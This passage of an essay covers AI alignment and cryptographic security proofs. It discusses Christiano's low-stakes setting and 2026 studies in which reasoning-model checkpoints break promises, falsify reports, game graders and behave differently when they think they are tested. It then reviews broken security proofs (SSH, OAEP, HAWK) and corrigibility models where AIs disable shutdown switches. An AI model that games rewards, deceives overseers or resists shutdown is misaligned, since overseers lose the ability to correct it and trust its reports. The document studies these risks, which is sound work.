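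This is a good answer to the charge that the special case is trivial. It still leaves out catastrophes, and Christiano didn't claim otherwise. He divided alignment roughly into the low-stakes case and handling catastrophes, and admitted he didn't quite know how to formulate the second part.

In one possible formulation, developers have a reliable but expensive detector for catastrophic actions. Their goal is to build an AI that never sets off the detector in real use and performs about as well as the best AI that meets this condition. They could in principle solve this by testing the AI in every possible situation and training it on each failure, but there are far too many situations, and some are nearly impossible to fake. For instance, an AI could wait to take a catastrophic action until a public blockchain is as long as it will be in 2030.

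Christiano started with low stakes partly because they are easier to define. He also expected that a good objective would require finding out what the model knows, and a model that plans treachery presumably knows that it does. His later work took up this idea.

The boundary between the two parts can also move, because how much a single decision can matter depends on the AI's abilities and what people have connected it to. A company could therefore leave the low-stakes setting just by giving the same model access to more systems.

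### Evidence from reward-seeking models

Looking back on Christiano's proposal, one reader argued that existing techniques are good enough to consider the low-stakes problem solved, and therefore outer alignment mostly solved. The reader didn't expect a formal proof, because of edge cases. Research from 2026 on *reward-seeking* gives some reason to doubt the reader's conclusion. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its outputs.

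As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like an aligned one. Højmark and colleagues told the two apart by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Putting the claims in the prompt would have worked less well, because models often suspect they are being tested. The grader and the leadership had to want different things, because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

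The researchers then gave the model a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish. They used checkpoints (saved copies) from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. In a second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, the late checkpoint's behavior also depended more on what it had learned the grader rewarded, according to the team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

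To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. One weakness is that both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, perhaps because honesty came up in them so often. The team also could not rule out that some detail of the documents favoured one authority.

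These results partly support the optimistic reader. When the late checkpoint believed that honesty would be rewarded, it was honest nine times in ten. In a low-stakes setting the grading never stops, so a model like this should mostly behave well if its grader is good. But it will also act on the grader's mistakes, so its behaviour depends on the quality of the objective.

Objectives are not yet that good. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which models could score highly by doing something unintended. Every model they tested did so at non-negligible rates in most of the settings, and training models to reason by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) substantially raised the rate. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of such training in which models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the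 researchers told them to look for cheats. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that when AISI tried to reproduce an Anthropic result, models consistently learned to cheat but only inconsistently became misaligned in other ways.

Safety training had mixed effects on o3. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) measured how often the model reasoned about grading or oversight that was not part of the test scenario, both before safety training and in the released version. In the test about falsifying reports, this reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In an impossible coding task, the reasoning fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. In a test where high scores would stop the model from being deployed, the reasoning rose from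 23.5 to 54.5 percent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Even the improvement in the falsified reports test is ambiguous, because OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned better reasons or had learned not to state its reasons.

A model's reason for seeking reward matters a great deal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers models that seek reward notably safer than classic schemers, partly because separate copies generally don't share a goal. A model that only wants approval for its current work belongs in the low-stakes setting, where a better objective would improve it, but a model that seeks approval until it has enough power to do without it does not. Højmark's measurement can't distinguish the two. Reading the model's reasoning may not help either, since *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning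 with so many layers of guessing what the testers want that it can be interpreted in almost any way.

The findings also weaken Turner's third premise, that models probably wouldn't end up mainly pursuing reward, because more reinforcement learning made a model more responsive to what it believed was rewarded. However, a model can respond to reward and still pursue other things. The findings strengthen his first premise, because a model that seeks the grader's approval is the kind that would exploit the grader's mistakes.

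The claim that the low-stakes problem is largely solved seems defensible for work that people can check. But Christiano was most worried about work that people can't check, and success on checkable tasks is weak evidence of success there. So anyone who considers the low-stakes problem largely solved may be leaving out its hard part.

### Applying the three checks

Not every known failure has a counterpart in the subproblem. Flattery has one, but the model that waits for a decisive chance does not. The agent that runs past the coin appears only as a temporary problem, because developers can retrain it once the coin moves.

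A plainly unsafe system could satisfy the formal statement. An AI that makes all 100 million decisions perfectly while waiting for one that would give it control has no regret. The bound also allows less dramatic failures. A permitted gap of 10 million units would let an AI fail completely on 10 million decisions, which might include those for every customer in one town. Christiano's definition allows this because it assumes that people care only about the average.

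The formula provides part of a route for removing the assumption, because it specifies how the guarantee weakens. The permitted gap grows in proportion to ρ. In the example with 100 million decisions, raising ρ from 1 to 10 brings the gap to 100 million units, which is as much as the AI could lose if every decision were worth 1 unit and it got all of them wrong. Developers can reduce the gap by retraining faster. If they cut the latency from 1,000 decisions to 100, the gap doesn't reach 100 million until ρ is 100. But faster retraining can't help with an action that prevents the developers from ever retraining the AI again. That requires a solution to the catastrophic half of the problem.

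## Cryptography: security proofs and the attacks they left out

The low-stakes setting leaves out the AI model that waits for one decisive chance. Cryptographers can't leave out such an opponent, because they protect messages from people who look for the weakest point and attack it. Since the early 1980s, they have proved theorems about what these attackers can achieve. Each theorem depends on a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker can see and do, and doesn't cover an attacker who can do something else.

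### A game the attacker must not win

In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keeps a second key secret to decrypt it. Defining when such a scheme is secure is surprisingly hard. One early definition required only that nobody could work out the secret key. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, points out that a scheme could meet this definition by ignoring the key and sending the message unencrypted. Another definition required that nobody could recover the whole message, which allows a scheme to encrypt the second half and leave the first half readable. Designers still built schemes and proved that they met definitions like these, and other people later broke them.

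Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, set a much higher standard. An eavesdropper with limited computing power must find it hard to extract any information about the message at all. This is *semantic security*, and cryptographers now usually state it as an equivalent game:

1. The attacker receives the public key and chooses two messages of the same length.
2. A referee tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it, and gives the attacker the result (the *ciphertext*).
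3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

The scheme is secure if, for every efficient attacker,

P[the guess is right] ≤ 1/2 + ε(n),

where n is the length of the key and ε(n) eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction. An efficient attacker is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

An attacker can always win this game against a deterministic scheme, in which the same message always produces the same ciphertext. She encrypts both messages with the public key and sees which result matches the ciphertext she was given. This is a practical danger whenever there are few likely messages, such as "yes" and "no" in a vote.

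Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random. In a simplified version of their scheme, the receiver publishes a number N and keeps its two prime factors secret. Suppose N is 77, or 7 × 11. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random number r and sends the remainder of r² on division by 77. To encrypt a 1, she sends the remainder of −r². With r = 2 the ciphertexts for 0 and 1 are 4 and 73, and with r = 3 they are 9 and 68, so an attacker can no longer check a guess by encrypting it and comparing the results. The receiver decrypts by dividing the ciphertext by 7. Ciphertexts for 0 leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4, and ciphertexts for 1 leave 3, 5 or 6. When N has hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart without the factors. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who could win the game could also solve this problem.

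The definition kept the difficulty of the original problem because it covers every efficient attacker instead of listing known attacks. Goldreich thinks designers should assume nothing about an attacker except her computing power, because the attacks that do harm are usually ones the designer didn't expect. Christiano aims for similar coverage when he rejects an alignment proposal if there is any plausible story in which it fails. But nobody has given "plausible story" an exact definition like the one cryptographers have for "efficient algorithm".

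But the definition limits what the attacker may do. In this game she only receives a ciphertext and tries to work out the hidden bit from it. In the example, if she multiplies the ciphertext 4 by −1, she gets 73, which flips the hidden 0 to a 1 without her reading it. If she can then persuade the receiver to decrypt 73, she learns the original bit. Cryptographers added this power in a stronger game, the *chosen-ciphertext attack*, in which the attacker may have any ciphertext decrypted except the one she has to identify. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme is not secure against this attack. Goldreich recalls that people once considered such unrestricted attacks contrived, but that they turned out to harm real systems.

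### The SSH attack

SSH is the protocol administrators use to log in to remote computers. In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre analysed how it encrypts data. They showed that the protocol as specified was theoretically insecure, because an attacker with enough control over the network could win a guessing game. They also proved that any one of several small changes would make it secure, even against chosen-ciphertext attacks.

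In *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), Albrecht, Paterson and Watson recovered pieces of the plaintext by exploiting the way a server receives data. Each SSH packet begins with its own length, which is encrypted like the rest, so the server has to decrypt the length and act on it before it can check whether the packet is genuine.

Suppose a clerk receives telegrams in code, and the first word of each gives the number of words to follow. A spy copies one coded word from the middle of someone else's telegram and sends it to the clerk as the start of a new one, followed by gibberish. The clerk decodes the word as a number and waits for that many words before reporting a forgery. By counting the words sent before the report, the spy learns what the coded word stood for. The attack on SSH works similarly, except that the number the server reads differs somewhat from the original text.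 In the default encryption mode, the attacker could calculate the text from that number.

The leading implementation, OpenSSH, happened to make this harder. To stop attackers from overloading the server, it ended the connection if the length was above 2¹⁸ bytes. The length is a 32-bit number, so a random one passes this check only if its first 14 bits are all zero, which has probability 2⁻¹⁴, or about one in 16,000. The server reacted differently to different failures, so the attacker could tell when a length had passed and learn 14 bits of the text. A second check reduced the probability to 2⁻¹⁸, about one in 262,000, but an attacker who passed both could learn all 32 bits by counting the bytes the server accepted before it reported an error. An attacker who guessed 32 bits would be right about once in four billion attempts and couldn't tell which guess was right.

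These probabilities are small, and each failure ended the connection. Against an unmodified server, Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times but never 32 bits in the time they had. They demonstrated the 32-bit attack only after altering the server to make the first check easier to pass. The danger was greater for a program that reconnected automatically and sent the same password each time. By choosing which connections to attack, an attacker could recover 32 bits of the password in at most 16,400 connections.

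The 2002 proof missed this because its model of decryption took in a complete packet and returned either a message or a single kind of error. The model had no length field, so it didn't represent the server waiting for more data or responding differently to different errors. One of the modified versions that Bellare and his colleagues had proved secure would be vulnerable to the same attack if programmers added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. An attacker could win the guessing game against it every time by choosing two messages, one containing a block that the server would reject as a length and the other a block it would accept, and then watching whether the server closed the connection. Three other modified versions resist the attack, though Albrecht and colleagues noted that this doesn't prove them secure against attacks of this kind.

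Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, extended the model to include an attacker who can deliver a ciphertext in pieces and see which kind of error occurs. The receiver stores the pieces, decrypts the length, and waits for that much data. They proved that SSH is secure in this model if it uses a different encryption mode, counter mode.

This was a real repair, because the new theorem covers the behaviour that the old one left out. But Paterson and Watson knew which behaviour to add because someone had already used it in an attack. A model made this way can still omit the behaviour that the next attack uses, such as a small difference in how long a computer takes to reply.

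### An error in a proof

The SSH proof was correct, but its definition of security was too narrow. OAEP, a method of preparing messages for RSA encryption, had the opposite problem. Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994. RSA on its own is deterministic and so loses the guessing game. OAEP first mixes the message with a fresh random number r, using two publicly known scrambling functions G and H:

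s = (message followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r),  t = r ⊕ H(s).

The symbol ⊕ means flipping the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1. The sender then applies RSA to s and t together. The receiver reverses the steps and rejects the result if the zeros are missing.

Cryptographers believed that Bellare and Rogaway had proved OAEP secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks when used with RSA or any other function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse without a key. The argument was that an attacker who produces an acceptable ciphertext must already know the message inside it, so she learns nothing by having it decrypted. This holds for an attacker who starts from scratch, but in 2001 Victor Shoup pointed out that the attacker in the guessing game also has the referee's ciphertext. She might be able to alter it into another acceptable one without knowing what either contains, much as multiplying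 by −1 flips a bit in Goldwasser and Micali's scheme. Shoup described a hypothetical function that would let her do this, and showed that no proof of the usual kind could cover every function.

By then OAEP was part of a widely used standard. Fortunately for its users, Eiichiro Fujisaki and three colleagues proved in the same year that OAEP is secure with RSA in particular. Their proof uses algebraic properties of RSA that other functions may lack, and it gives a weaker guarantee for a given key length.

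James Manger also published an attack on a version of OAEP in 2001. Koblitz and Menezes (2019) explain in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* that the attack used information about why the receiver had rejected a ciphertext, such as the wording of the error or the time before it appeared. Within about a year, researchers had found both a flaw in OAEP's proof and a behaviour that the proof's threat model omitted, but only the omitted behaviour let anyone read a message.

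### A false assumption about hardness

A security proof can also fail because the problem it relies on is easier than people thought, as 3SUM was. This happened in 2026 to HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Digital signatures let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers and had entered it in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

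HAWK uses the grid of points with whole-number coordinates. The secret key is a set of short arrows that can be added and subtracted to reach every point of the grid. The public key reveals only the arrows' lengths and the angles between them. In two dimensions, the secret might be the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The public key would then be their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their inner product, 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. Anyone could find arrows that fit these numbers by trial and error, but that is impractical in HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, where the grid has 1,024 dimensions.

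The arrows also have extra algebraic structure, which keeps the keys small and makes signing fast. In *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025), van Gent and Pulles proved that an attacker who knew one more symmetry of the grid could reduce the problem to one with at most half as many dimensions. They didn't know such a symmetry, and their result did not affect HAWK's security at the time. NIST advanced HAWK to the third round in May 2026. According to Straznickas and Weis in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, NIST wrote in its second-round report that earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to structure like HAWK's.

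Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry. HAWK builds its coordinates from powers of a number ζ, and the symmetry replaces ζ with −ζ. Earlier attacks on similar problems had used a different symmetry. From the public key alone, the attacker can construct a smaller lattice in which one of the shortest arrows records what the new symmetry does to the secret key. She finds the shortest arrows, identifies the right one with a simple test, and uses it to compute a working key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert on lattices like HAWK's. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and published it on July 28.

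The attack on HAWK-512 requires finding shortest vectors in lattices of dimension 257, while the designers had expected an attacker to need blocks of dimension 452. Straznickas and Weis estimate that this reduces the work from 2¹⁵⁰ elementary operations to 2¹⁰⁸, and for HAWK-1024 from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². They also recovered keys in a few hours on one server for HAWK-256, a small version the designers had published as a target.

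Anthropic describes this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is roughly right for the dimension, but the exponent of the estimated number of operations needed to break HAWK-512 fell by only 28 percent. Nobody can carry out 2¹⁰⁸ operations, and the number still grows exponentially with the size of the key, but the scheme no longer had the security its designers had claimed. They withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack because, as The Hacker News (2026) reported, straightforward repairs such as doubling the parameters would have made it uncompetitive.

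HAWK's designers chose a special case of the problem of matching up lattices because its algebraic structure made it more efficient. *Beyond LWE* (2026) notes that the attack depends on that structure, so the general problem may be as hard as ever.

### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have long argued that cryptographers claim too much for their proofs. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they wrote that the theorem-proof style often has limited relevance to the security of real systems and can mislead people. They prefer to call these results "arguments", because outsiders take "proof" to mean certainty and may stop looking for flaws.

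Their 2019 survey collects many examples, including TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that its encryption method was secure, using a model that left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a standard length. Two years later other researchers used padding errors to recover text. The designers changed the protocol, and in 2011 a new proof covered the changed version, with a warning that it assumed attackers could not tell why decryption had failed. A 2013 attack used tiny differences in timing to determine the reason for the failure. The 2018 version of TLS dropped this encryption method.

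In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of security for the procedure two Bluetooth devices use to agree on a secret key. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke the procedure. The devices send each other points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and then compare a short code to check that nobody has tampered with the points. In Lindell's proof the code depended on the whole point, but in real devices it depended only on the first coordinate. An attacker between the devices could therefore change the second coordinates to zero, and a quarter of the time both devices would end up with zero as their secret key.

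Koblitz and Menezes also object to new hardness assumptions that designers invent for one scheme. Analysts have little reason to study such an assumption, because if they refute it, the designers can replace it with a slightly different one and keep the scheme. For example, researchers refuted four successive assumptions behind some early methods of program obfuscation. HAWK partly fits this pattern. In 2024 analysts used a symmetry to break the assumption behind its first security argument, and the designers amended the assumption to allow for that symmetry. They could not do the same after the 2026 attack, because it recovered the key itself.

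In a scathing reply to the original critique, Goldreich argued that the important change in the 1980s was in what cryptographers proved, and that when someone breaks a scheme that meets a bad definition, the definition is at fault. He thought intuition especially dangerous in cryptography because designers rely on their own when the attacker's is the one that matters. If a rigorous analysis contained a mistake, he thought researchers should do the analysis more carefully. He was stricter than his opponents about the *random oracle model*, which treats functions like OAEP's G and H as perfectly random. He wanted to abolish it because people had come to mistake passing a useful sanity check for real security.

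Jonathan Katz, another cryptographer, called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject these proofs for falling short of the standards of pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes quote the remark with approval. They agree that proofs force designers to be precise, and that they rule out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others.

Goldreich's diagnosis fits SSH, since the 2002 theorem was true and its definition was too narrow. But he wrote before the 2009 attack, and knowing that the definition was at fault would not have protected an administrator who had relied on the theorem. A proof cannot reveal that its threat model omits something, so people have to compare the model with the running system. Both sides could accept this. They differ more over whether better definitions can ever cover all the attacks. Koblitz and Menezes consider it hopeless to model everything that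 a physical device might leak, and recommend dealing with leaks case by case. The history of TLS partly supports them. Still, each new definition ruled out the attacks that had prompted it, and case-by-case fixes alone would not have given anyone that assurance.

### Secure parts in an insecure combination

A component can also meet a good security definition and still fail because of the system around it. Suppose an auctioneer collects sealed bids, each encrypted bit by bit with Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, and opens them after the deadline. Alice bids 100. A rival can't read her bid, but he can copy it and flip the last bit, which turns 100 into 101. He can also multiply each ciphertext by a random square so that his bid doesn't look like a copy. He wins by 1 without knowing either bid. The encryption kept the bids secret, which is all its definition requires, but the auction also needed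 them to be independent.

SSH numbers its packets so that the receiver will notice if one is missing, and the count starts during the unencrypted opening of the connection. In 2023 Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk showed that an attacker could insert a harmless message during the opening and then delete the first encrypted packet. With some common encryption modes, the numbers still matched and neither side noticed. Someone who studied only the encrypted packets could have missed this attack, because it begins during the unencrypted opening.

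In 2001, Ran Canetti proposed a definition called *universal composability* that is meant to rule out such failures. The designer first describes an ideal version of the task, in which a trusted party carries it out. For the auction, this party would take each bid in private, announce only that it had arrived, and reveal all the bids at the end. The designer must then show that the real protocol is as good as the ideal version in any surroundings.

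The surroundings are represented by a program called the *environment*. It chooses everyone's inputs, sees everyone's outputs, and can exchange messages with the attacker throughout. The protocol is secure if, for every efficient attacker on the real version, there is an efficient *simulator* that attacks the ideal version so similarly that no efficient environment can tell which version it is dealing with:

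|P[environment answers "real" in the real version] − P[environment answers "real" in the ideal version]| ≤ ε(n).

The auction above fails this test. An environment can give Alice a random even bid and check whether the rival's bid is always 1 higher. In the ideal version, the simulator must give the trusted party an actual number before the bids are opened. It has no copy of Alice's bid to alter, so it can only guess.

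Canetti proved that if a larger protocol is secure when it uses the ideal version of a part, it remains secure when designers replace the ideal version with any real protocol that meets the definition. If someone could detect the replacement, the larger protocol and everything around it could serve as an environment that distinguishes the real part from the ideal one, which the definition rules out. Designers can replace many copies one at a time, and the small differences between real and ideal at most add up.

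This guarantee is hard to achieve. In the same year, Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed that two parties cannot build even a digital sealed envelope that meets the definition without outside help, such as a random string they both trust. The guarantee also depends on how well the designer describes the ideal task and the real system. If she forgets that servers wait for packets of a certain length, a proof of universal composability won't reveal the omission. Koblitz and Menezes list universally composable signatures among the many cases where later researchers found fault with a security model.

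When a problem is divided into parts, each part has to meet a stronger standard to be safe in every combination than to be safe on its own. Secrecy was a sensible goal for encryption alone, but it was too weak for the auction. Researchers who split alignment into a good objective and faithful learning have no equivalent of Canetti's definition, so they can't yet say how strong each half would have to be.

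### How cryptographers find their mistakes

Cryptographers corrected these definitions largely because other people attacked their work in public. They publish their schemes in full, and anyone may try to break them. In its *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, NIST encouraged people to look for attacks and for errors in the specifications and security proofs. In an earlier NIST competition, researchers completely broke a candidate called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. Nobody was relying on SIKE or HAWK yet, so the designers lost only their work. SSH was already in use worldwide, but its maintainers could release a new version that made the attack harder.

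Alignment researchers have some of this. Members of the public constantly attack deployed models, and companies have disclosed serious incidents. But outsiders can't inspect the most capable models the way they could inspect HAWK. METR's reviewers, for example, had to judge Anthropic's case on misalignment from the company's own report.

A successful attack on an encryption or signature scheme is also often easy to confirm. Anyone who doubted the HAWK attack could run the code and check that the recovered key signs messages. But Mythos Preview also devised a faster attack on a weakened form of the AES cipher that takes too much computation to run in full, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Evidence about alignment is usually harder to interpret than either attack. Investigators could rerun the Mythos 5 incident in simulation and still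 couldn't settle what had caused it. A deceptively aligned model might also behave better when it is being tested, which SSH doesn't do.

Failures of alignment have been survivable so far, and researchers can learn from them as cryptographers learned from SSH. People like Soares worry about a failure that nobody could correct. Cryptographers face a milder form of this problem. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them in twenty years if someone has broken the scheme by then, and no update will protect messages she already has. Cryptographers are therefore replacing today's public-key encryption before anyone has built a quantum computer that can break it. They know which schemes to replace because Peter Shor showed in 1994 that such a machine could efficiently factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms, and those schemes depend on these two problems being hard.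 Alignment researchers would have to prepare for a system that doesn't exist yet without any comparably exact result about what it could do.

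## Game models of an AI that allows itself to be switched off

Developers can recover from many alignment failures if they can still switch the AI off and correct it. But an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop them, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off.

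Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this worry into a small formal problem. An agent takes one action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. The programmers have a utility function N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, S, that rewards shutting down. The *shutdown problem* is to combine N and S so that the agent

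- shuts down when someone presses the button,
- has no incentive to prevent this,
- has no incentive to press the button or provoke someone into pressing it,
- builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and
- otherwise maximises N.

Suppose the agent expects to earn 100 units from normal work. If it gets 50 for shutting down, it will give up some of its earnings to keep people away from the shutdown button. If it gets 150, it may do something harmful on purpose so that they press it. The programmers could add penalties for interfering, but Soares and colleagues thought the agent would still look for ways round them. They compared this approach to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

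### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the 2015 paper, had proposed making the agent indifferent to the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that took the action a before the button was pressed receives S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The first term gives the agent the score it would have expected without the press, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same score with or without a press, so it won't give up any of that score to make a press more or less likely. After a press, the correction is fixed, so the agent can raise its score only by maximising S, which means shutting down.

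Soares and colleagues reported two failures of their own proposal. In the first, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery. Making the machinery stop on command would lower N by 1. If the machinery kept running after a shutdown, S would fall by 1,000, but the correction would rise by 1,000 to compensate. The agent therefore builds machinery that doesn't stop on command.

In the second failure, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, it gets 5 on average. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[N | no press] is 10. The correction gives the agent 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead commit to doing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that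 people would press the button for it.

Soares and colleagues called the model a toy and the problem wide open. Even S is hard to write down, since an agent that stops work halfway through a construction job could hurt someone. But they stated the problem precisely enough to prove that their own solution failed and to give later researchers specific failures to avoid.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, changed the agent's goal instead. Their robot wants to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her, and it can

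- act at once, bypassing her,
- switch itself off, which is worth 0, or
- propose the action and wait for her either to allow it or to switch the robot off.

She knows U, so if she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while acting is worth E[U]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

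For example, suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting is worth 9, because the human prevents the bad outcome. The robot gains 2 by leaving the switch alone because it has the same goal as the human.

The argument works only if her decision carries information about U. If lightning might switch the robot off at random, waiting would be worth a weighted average of 7 and 0, so the robot would do better to protect itself.

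A human who makes mistakes falls between these cases. If she chooses wrongly with probability p, waiting is worth 9(1 − p) − 2p, or 9 − 11p. Acting becomes better once p exceeds 2/11, about 18 percent. Sometimes people would want the AI to act without waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't have an off switch.

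The incentive to wait also shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Let q be the probability the robot gives to the bad outcome. With a perfect human, the robot gains 20q units by waiting instead of acting, which is 2 units when q is 0.1 but only 0.02 when q is 0.001. The human error rate the robot will tolerate is 2q/(1 + q), which also falls as q falls. A robot that is 99 percent sure will override a human who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting and will override anyone who might make a mistake.

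Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

Later work relaxed the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows the action's value, which gives the robot new reasons to disable the switch. Even a perfectly rational human can make the wrong choice if the robot has seen something the human hasn't.

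### A robot with the wrong model

The waiting argument uses the robot's own beliefs about U, so it protects the human only if those beliefs are reasonable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what a programming error can do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a machine learns a person's goals from her behaviour.)

In Ryan Carey's game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

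The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, as it should be according to the theory. But it prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change what it does. In 5 percent of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These games reduce her average by 2.5. She can never get more than 2 in the others, so her average is negative whatever she does. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on.

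Carey then hard-wired the robot to obey a shutdown command. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives her a payoff of 1 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the other, an average of 0.9. But if the robot can bypass the point where the command works, her losses return. Utility indifference prevents the robot from doing this only when the bypass leaves it worse off. If the robot gains even slightly, for instance by reusing the button's hardware, it will bypass the command.

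Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left wrongly specified models to future work, so Carey did not contradict their theorem. But people need an off switch most when the programmers have made a mistake, and the theorem's protection can fail in those cases. Carey recommended a small, separately verified shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the system was badly wrong.

### Fully updated deference

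Eliezer Yudkowsky, another researcher behind the 2015 paper, objects that the incentive to defer is temporary even without a programming error. The robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. It could instead disable the switch, study her until it knows as much as she does, and then decide for itself. He calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

In the earlier example, suppose that studying her reveals U exactly but lowers the payoff by c. Studying her is then worth 9 − c, while waiting is worth 9 − 11p, so the robot disables the switch whenever c is less than 11p. If she errs 5 percent of the time and c is 0.3, waiting is worth 8.45 and studying her is worth 8.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility as an important limitation of their model.

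The human loses nothing in this example, because the robot learns the truth and abandons the action if it is bad. The danger is that a robot might learn the wrong thing. In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an AI with a flawed rule for learning what people want. The AI aims to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has a reason to pay attention to people until it learns the colour, but after that it has no reason to let them stop it. Because it can predict this, it may resist shutdown from the start.

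Alexander published replies from Russell, one of the researchers who devised the off-switch game. Russell argued that an AI could become certain of such a goal only if its programmers had given every reasonable goal a probability of zero. With a broader prior it would stay cautious and ask permission. People might object even to the action "keep observing", so the original argument for waiting applies to it too, unless the AI knows it is harmless. Russell added that an AI whose final goal was 0.1 percent off, giving people 99.9 percent of the possible value, would probably still do far better than people could unaided.

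Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently write to settle on values far from human ones. An AI with a perfect rule would never need correcting, but it still wouldn't be one that accepts correction.

Alexander thought the dispute depended on whether an AI's model of what people want could become wrong in a way that couldn't be corrected. Russell is right that a broad enough prior leaves room for correction, but an AI also needs an accurate model of how people's behaviour reflects their values, and he doesn't supply one. Yudkowsky asserts without proof that every rule people can write would end in disaster. His last point seems the strongest, because it holds even if Russell is right about the prior.

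The game also assumes much of its answer. Its robot is already trying to do what the human wants, which makes it aligned by Christiano's definition. A shop assistant who wants to serve customers well will welcome correction from someone who knows them better, but one who is waiting for a chance to rob the safe will not. The game does not include an AI like the second assistant.

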